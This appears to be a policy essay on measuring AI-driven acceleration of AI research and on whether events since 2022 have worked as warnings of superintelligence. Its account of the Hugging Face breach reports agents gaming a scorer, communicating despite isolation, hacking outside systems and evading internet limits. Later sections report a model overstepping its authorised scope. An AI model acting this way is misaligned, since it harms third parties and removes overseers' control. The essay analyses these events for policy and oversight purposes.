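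Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength by rearranging the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes this factor 1. The third is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

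There is almost no direct evidence about the middle factor, the extra research effort that comes from one more point of capability. For the product to exceed 1, each point has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

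Cunningham and colleagues think the actual gain has been smaller. Engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The benefit had been unclear in February 2025, and the company's models had gained 16 points since then, which implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, so the true average may be even lower.

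Without rounding, 8.7% times 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, so each round of progress adds less than the one before. A 10% increase in research effort would eventually lead to a further 5.6%, then about 3%, and so on, for a total of about 23%. Their formula also implies a result they do not report. If staff and chips kept growing at their old rates and the loop strength stayed at 0.56, capability would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help, and then hold that pace. So even a doubling of the pace would not show that progress had become self-sustaining.

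The loop is probably getting stronger, because 9% is an average over a period in which models became much more useful to researchers. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with its staff's. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the condition is not yet met but could be soon.

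### When better methods need more chips

The conventional way to calculate algorithmic progress assumes that algorithmic efficiency multiplies the effect of training compute. If so, a tenfold improvement in algorithms is worth as much as ten times the chips, and a company could keep making progress without expanding its data centre.

Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the most valuable inventions help more at larger scales contradicts this assumption. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider an extreme alternative:

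C = min(A, T) × T

Under the alternative formula, better algorithms help only until A equals T. Suppose both start at 100, so capability is 10,000 under either formula. AI researchers then improve the algorithms tenfold, with the same chips. The conventional formula gives 100,000, but the alternative still gives 10,000, because 100 units of compute are too little for the new methods to help. If the company later increases its compute tenfold, capability under the alternative rises at once to a million.

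The alternative therefore allows a longer wait followed by a larger jump. Automated research could build up a stock of methods that hardly affected benchmark scores until new data centres opened. A government would see little of this progress in the scores, but it could still track the construction of the data centres.

The truth probably lies between the two formulas. Companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If they faced a lasting shortage of chips, they or their AI systems might look for methods that made better use of small training runs.

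### Why a speed-up might not last

AI is likely to help with some parts of research more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a tenth, the total falls to 55%, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the gain could not exceed twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the process AI hasn't improved accounts for most of the compute.

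The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa prompted a discussion of what this implies, in which one reader said that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas but that good ideas turn up about as often as before.

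METR also tried spending more on AI agents that were asked to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that extra copies of today's models cannot simply replace researchers.

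More capable models also earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, so AI progress could accelerate even if the research loop were too weak to accelerate it alone. But shortages of electricity or capital could slow it, as could local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The acceleration might also be narrow. Models could become much better at tasks with checkable answers, such as optimising algorithms, without improving as much at work that needs judgement. Such models could still be dangerous, but they would not be superintelligent.

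### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up research inside a company. In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

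Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work. None of the work reached AL5.

The index could give an early signal because it rises well before AI can do research alone. But it measures who does the work, and a company could hand many tasks to AI without finishing sooner. Even if AI completed a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only a third faster.

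The index is also hard to check. Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can see the totals but not the records. A change in how staff describe their work, or in how the models rate it, could move the index even if the research stayed the same.

### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's safety policy includes a more direct test with two conditions (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

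In September, Anthropic did not consider the threshold met. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's safety tests, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment the same week. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

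METR had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR judged Anthropic to be improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate depends on the method.

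| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 times |

A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply to numbers this uncertain. METR warned that growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. It also noted that its benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. But even a correct estimate could be out of date within months if AI automates more of the research.

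When Mythos Preview's scores jumped in the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cause might be luck or an unusually large increase in training compute. METR, which had access to internal data, is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the later acceleration. An outsider with only the public scores could not have ruled out that explanation.

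Staff surveys are much less informative. In October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is different from the pace of a whole company. METR had already criticised Anthropic's reliance on an earlier survey in its May review, partly because the sample was small.

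The test has not given much early warning so far. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, almost four months before the review came out. Specialists were surprised too. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

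A doubled pace is close to what the loop of strength 0.56 would eventually produce, so progress could continue at a steady, faster rate. Cotra points out that if the acceleration instead compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

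### OpenAI's claim and the view from outside

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the definition and did the measuring, so outsiders have to take its word. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The milestone could still be a fairly early sign, since it will have come 18 months before a full AI researcher if OpenAI meets its target of March 2028.

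In September, Naam argued that the rate of AI progress had not kept rising, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Anyone can check his argument because it uses published results, which is an advantage over Anthropic's index. But if a company withholds its best models, as Anthropic did, published results show an acceleration late. OpenAI later reported a doubled success rate, which also counts against his reading. METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4 times, when it included other laboratories. This gives Naam's view some support, since a speed-up at one company may partly reflect catching up with others.

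More than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the subject the same month. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it says that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Readers can question how this forecast extends the trends, but only events can show whether it is right. If it is, it would give nearly two years' notice. The paper's list of authors may matter more than the forecast date, because it includes senior people from two competing companies as well as academics who have long warned about the risks.

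### Reporting the figures

Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly and has urged other developers to do the same, so that governments, researchers and the public can follow the pace. Because publication is voluntary, a company can choose a flattering measure or stop publishing when the numbers become awkward. And if companies defined "leads" differently, nobody could compare their figures.

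To help estimate the strength of the feedback loop, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to disclose how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. No public data exist on how much companies spend on running models for research. A simple first step would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would barely help without more compute, then chips are the bottleneck and automated researchers will add less than one would expect from their number.

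The loop's strength would have one advantage over the time horizon as a warning signal, because it has a critical value of 1 and nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to superintelligence. A government could watch the estimate approach 1. It still couldn't predict when superintelligence would arrive once the estimate passed 1, because the acceleration could be narrow or short-lived.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people. Others would track whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people can still oversee the research. Anthropic has published some figures of this kind. In one week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety. For research done by AI, the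 share that went to safety was about 12%. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and a person sees about 50 of these.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn even from a cooperative company. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised a separate company report within weeks. His concern is reasonable, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and readers can't tell how much each motive influenced the redactions.

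Confidential reporting to governments could ease this conflict. Officials would see the evidence, while the public would see only the estimated speed-up and its margin of error. This would require officials who could interpret the data and keep it secret. Outside evaluators could do part of the work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own staff. METR is funded by donations, not by the companies it assesses, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, although it does accept free use of their models. But METR still needed an invitation from Anthropic, and a company with more to hide might not offer one.

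## Whether events since 2022 have worked as alarms

Even a well-measured acceleration is useful as a warning only if people respond to it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments and companies have had several occasions to conclude that superintelligence might be close and act on that. Later events are a fair test of Yudkowsky's and Grace's arguments, since both had made them by then.

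### Four tests

A fire alarm for superintelligence would have to give evidence that superintelligence is near, make that common knowledge, get people to agree on what to do, and get them to do it in time.

Warning shots often fail the first test because they can show that AI is dangerous without showing that superintelligence is near. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI companies contain their own models poorly, and a 30% chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years. She then learns that one company's models have escaped and attacked another company. She had put the chance of such an escape this year at 50% if containment was poor and 2% if it was good, so she should now be 86% sure that it is poor. But even a fairly weak system can escape poor containment, so she had put the chance of an escape at 15% if superintelligence is near and 10% if it isn't. Her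 estimate for superintelligence should therefore rise only from 30% to 39%.

The distinction matters because a company may be able to fix its containment within months, while a government that believes superintelligence is five years away has to start work that takes years.

### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

Specialists learned little from ChatGPT, since OpenAI had been selling access to closely related models for months. It mattered because anyone could use it. By one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users after two months, and most people who tried it knew that others had too. This made it common knowledge that a computer could write fluent prose, but people disagreed about whether that was a step towards superintelligence or a sophisticated form of autocomplete.

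The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was still about 50% in 2025, although models had become far more capable. Pew asked about daily life, so many respondents may have been thinking of jobs or privacy.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause, and in July Musk announced a competing laboratory, xAI.

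That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made it common knowledge that the people building the technology thought it might kill everyone. But unlike the letter, which had a plan but not the companies' support, the statement gave no date and proposed no measures, which is probably partly why so many competitors could sign it.

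Governments did respond. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in Britain that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. European legislators added rules for general-purpose models to their AI Act. This was quick by the standards of government, but President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the reporting duty after about fifteen months.

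### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

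Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

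Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a general way to get the test answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had done it, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some took risks with their own scores to help the others. The first explanations of the agents' motives were too simple. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers.

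The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, about six weeks before the attack. An alert in June did not lead anyone to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. So even a company with many specialists and its own monitoring kept working after an alarm in the ordinary sense had gone off.

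The incident was strong evidence of danger. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and expected many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape from tests under current systems.

It was much weaker evidence that superintelligence was near. Hundreds of agents cooperating for days on a plan nobody gave them takes more advanced abilities than a single agent cheating on a test, so it should raise anyone's estimate somewhat. But METR's time horizon had already shown that models could handle long technical tasks, and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. One investigator, speaking for herself, thought the incident was more than halfway from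 the cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover. She expected agents to be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. If she is right, people could lose control of AI systems that are still well short of superintelligence, and a government that watched only for superintelligence could miss the danger.

The Hugging Face breach became widely known, but people who accepted the same facts drew opposite conclusions and did not agree on a remedy. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that safety would come from working in the open and giving every defender broad access to AI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), by the campaigner Andrea Miotti,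 called for governments to ban superintelligence rather than wait for another warning shot. According to The Decoder, METR asked for independent investigations of such incidents, in which researchers could run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

### Calls to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies, asked for less than the 2023 letter had. It called for preparations that would make it possible to slow the development of the most capable models if necessary. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature today can still support preparing for one. The letter led to a debate over when slowing down would be sensible and whether to prepare for it. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, many people became far more alarmed as details of the break-in came out.

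Dario Amodei took up the phrase in an essay on 12 September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to employees', that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of progress, and that the United States seek cooperation with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its rivals.

The replies came within days. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed to be paced and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and said Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Musk's endorsement is weak evidence of what his company will do, since he had also signed the 2023 letter.

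The commitments covered only the part of the plan that a company can carry out alone. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Even the first step has been difficult. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, evaluators were working inside the laboratories by late November but did not have the full access the companies had promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property.

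### What the companies stopped

Some work did stop, unlike in 2023. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got around a limit on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this second pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Within days the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

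OpenAI was responding to danger in each case. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it could gain that confidence without deciding how near superintelligence was.

Anthropic's delay is closer to acting on nearness, because the company raised its standards for a system that did not yet exist. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before training a more capable generation (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A reader of that post adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

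The delay doesn't give anyone outside Anthropic much time to prepare. If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, it grows by 30% in six weeks and 9% in two weeks. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That is a good reason to believe the delay hurt Anthropic's competitive position.

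Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's decision to delay training its latest model. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise may be unrelated to the delay, since the shares had fallen the week before and Reuters reported the same day that the company was planning an announcement about encryption. Still, slowing down may hurt a company less than its executives fear.

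### No brakes, and a voluntary accord

In late September President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

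The one-page accord asks for four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure that problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding".

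The break-in probably influenced the accord's request that companies make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord came just ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. But it treats the incident as a fault in the companies' controls and doesn't require them to slow down if models approach superintelligence. The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety, according to Basu.

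### Warnings in November

By late 2026 there was stronger evidence that superintelligence was near, because of METR's November findings about Anthropic's pace and week-long tasks. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* interprets Wang's statement as a reaction to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, with Claude's help. Nobody had yet verified the proof.

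Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Hours after Amodei's essay of 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Three and a half years earlier, in May 2023, OpenAI's leaders had called it conceivable that AI would exceed experts in most fields within ten years.

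These statements come closest to passing the first two tests, because senior people at three competing laboratories were saying publicly that superintelligence was a practical concern. There are still reasons to discount them. AI companies benefit when people believe their products will soon be enormously powerful, and Anthropic had completed the largest stock market flotation on record on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Investors bought the shares even though Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sceptics who thought language models could not lead to superintelligence also had no reason to change their minds just because executives disagreed.

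The executives also disagreed about a full pause. Amodei still considered one "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, while Ansari wanted one urgently. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. But at the end of November, the AI measures closest to passing dealt with exports of chips and other technology. Lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill.

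### A comparison with Three Mile Island

Incidents have changed policy in other industries. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake without damaging the reactor. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned his colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. OpenAI's missed signals in May and June look ordinary compared with the missed warning before Three Mile Island.

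President Carter set up a commission within two weeks of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and it reported in October. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the owners of similar reactors shut them down for changes, and by the end of the year the power companies had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. In CBS News polls, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after the accident. But American utilities had already almost stopped ordering reactors, because of rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity, so the accident affected the industry less than people sometimes claim.

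This happened quickly partly because the United States already had a regulator that could close a reactor. Amodei is asking Congress to create a similar power over AI models. Europe has rules on reporting serious AI incidents, but The Next Web notes that they may not apply to the model that did most of the work at Hugging Face. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied how Congress reacted to disasters such as oil spills and earthquakes, found that the reaction depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use the event to push for change. Such groups existed in 2026, but some wanted a ban, others wanted wider access to AI, and the White House wanted neither a slowdown nor binding rules.

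After Three Mile Island, regulators were also learning about reactors that would stay in use for decades. After an AI incident, companies learn how to contain the current generation of agents, but the next generation may behave differently. Even a response as quick as the one in 1979 might leave governments prepared mainly for a repeat of the last accident.

### How the two forecasts have done

Yudkowsky was right that the dispute would continue. No event since 2022 has convinced people who had different expectations that superintelligence is near. They have mostly interpreted each event to fit what they already believed. The arguments over whether Astra was AGI and what the break-in meant are close to what he described in 2017.

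His explanation for inaction, the fear of looking foolish, has held up less well. By November 2026, chief executives, a Nobel laureate and members of Congress were all talking about superintelligence in public, so anyone who raised the subject had respectable company, yet coordinated action was still slow. Amodei is concerned with authoritarian states, Trump with American dominance, and every company with its rivals. An alarm that made it acceptable to speak would not resolve these conflicts of interest and judgement.

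Grace's account of gradual escalation fits the companies' behavior well. In 2023 mostly outsiders asked for a pause, and no leading laboratory agreed to one. In 2026 employees asked for preparations, a chief executive endorsed them, his main rival matched one of his commitments within days, and both companies delayed work on new models. OpenAI also called its own accident a warning shot, which gave worried people something to cite, as Grace thought alarms could.

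Her account fits the American government less well. The government moved from a mandatory reporting order in 2023 to a voluntary accord in 2026, while the evidence of danger grew. A change of power can evidently reverse escalation, and the midterm results may now restart it.

The response has also been slow compared with the technology. Between March 2023 and November 2026, the best models' time horizon grew roughly 600-fold, to about a working week. Over the same period, the companies went from refusing a six-month pause to accepting delays of a few weeks.

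## When to regulate if a clear signal may not come

A chief executive can delay a model by giving an order, as Amodei did in November, but governments usually have to pass a law, write detailed rules and hire people to enforce them. Even a convincing signal helps a government only if it leaves enough time for these steps.

A government that prepares in advance needs less warning. Suppose superintelligence will arrive in January 2030, and a test result convinces every official of this in January 2028. If legislators take 18 months to pass a law and a new agency then takes a year to hire staff and set standards, the standards will be ready in July 2030, six months too late. If the agency already existed and could act within three months, an alarm as late as September 2029 would be early enough.

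### How long governments take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It could begin enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, in August 2026, five years and four months later. At METR's long-run average of one doubling every 196 days, the time horizon would grow about 900-fold in that time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the EU. The original proposal had no rules written for such models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT came out. Counting from ChatGPT's release, the response took three years and eight months. For the last year of that, companies had duties but the Commission couldn't yet fine them. Having a bill already in progress helped when legislators became worried about a new kind of model.

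| Measure | Starting point | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| Illinois audits of AI developers | State law, 2026 | 2028 | About 2 years |
| US curbs on share trading | "Flash Crash", May 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| US bank rescue | Treasury's request, September 2008 | October 2008 | 2 weeks |
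| US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX | Second fatal crash, March 2019 | March 2019 | 3 days |

The three fast responses all followed damage that everyone could see. The aviation and financial regulators already had the powers they needed, and in the bank rescue Congress mainly had to provide money. Even so, American regulators did not ground the 737 MAX after its first crash, and the second came less than five months later. After the bank rescue, Congress took until July 2010 to pass its detailed law on preventing another crisis. A government can order a halt within days, but it needs much longer to build a working system of tests and audits.

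Some people expect less warning than that for AI. Byrnes expects at most two years between a breakthrough and superintelligence, and a response at Illinois's pace would take all of that time. Cotra's extrapolation gives about a year of warning if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds.

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) warns that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if AI speeds up research, institutions will not keep pace, because people still need time to think and many institutions keep fixed schedules. In its example, if the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations,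 believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help officials decide faster, but Forethought concludes that some preparations, including reform of slow institutions, are feasible only before the acceleration begins.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A quick response can also be the wrong one. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission that thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from unpaved roads. A law to control dust would have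 done nothing about exhaust fumes.

Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic first asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But it didn't know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them, so early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping the information companies disclosed would help legislators write better rules later. By June 2026, Amodei considered the risks clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of Mythos Preview's ability to find weaknesses in software.

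Waiting to regulate may do more harm with AI than it did with cars. A government can order a car recall, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights. And if the danger is a superintelligence that people can't control, they may have no chance to correct the mistake of waiting.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. A temporary duty to report accidents fits this advice well, because legislators can drop it or extend it as they learn more. The advice is harder to apply to a ban, because people may not agree on whether it protected them from a catastrophe or deprived them of new medicines.

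### A simple model of the choice

A simple model shows which assumptions matter most. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A government can adopt rules now or wait for an alarm. The chance that the danger is real is p, the loss if nothing prevents it is L, and the rules cost c. Early rules work with probability e. If the government waits, an alarm comes in time with probability s, and the rules it then adopts always work. The expected costs are:

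Acting now: c + p(1 − e)L

Waiting: p[sc + (1 − s)L]

A government that regulates now bears the burden of the rules, c, whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real and the rules fail, it also suffers the loss, L. A government that waits bears neither if there is no danger. If the danger is real, it bears c when an alarm comes in time and suffers L when none does.

Suppose p is 0.1, L is 100, c is 1 and e is 0.5. Acting now has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 6. Waiting has an expected loss of 1.09 if s is 0.9 and 8.02 if s is 0.2. The two choices are equal when s is about 0.4, so people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about whether to trust alarms.

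Rearranging the formulas shows that acting now is cheaper when:

e − s > c(1 − ps)/(pL)

The right-hand side is roughly the cost of the rules divided by the expected loss. Here it is about 0.1, so early rules have to be about ten percentage points more likely to work than an alarm is to come in time. If L is 1,000, the gap only has to be about one point. When the loss is very large, the choice depends mainly on whether e exceeds s. But if L is 100 and p is 0.01, the expected loss is no bigger than the cost of the rules, so acting now is never worthwhile.

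In the model, the shorter warning before a breakthrough lowers s. But a breakthrough also lowers e, because legislators can't describe a method that nobody has invented.

| Case | e | s | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.05 |
| Breakthrough | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9 | 9.01 |
| Breakthrough, with rules that fit any method | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7 | 9.01 |

In the first two rows, the breakthrough makes both choices much worse but barely changes how they compare. Early rules have a clear advantage only in the last row, where an invention weakens them less. For instance, a duty to report serious incidents applies no matter how the model works.

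The model leaves out the option of acting now and then acting again later. If early rules fail and the chance of a timely alarm is still s, the expected loss from doing both is c + p(1 − e)[sc + (1 − s)L]. With the original numbers, that is 5.01 when s is 0.2, which is lower than for either acting once or waiting. When s is 0.9, it is 1.55, only about half a unit more than for waiting. Modest early rules therefore look like good insurance for a government that doesn't know how reliable alarms are.

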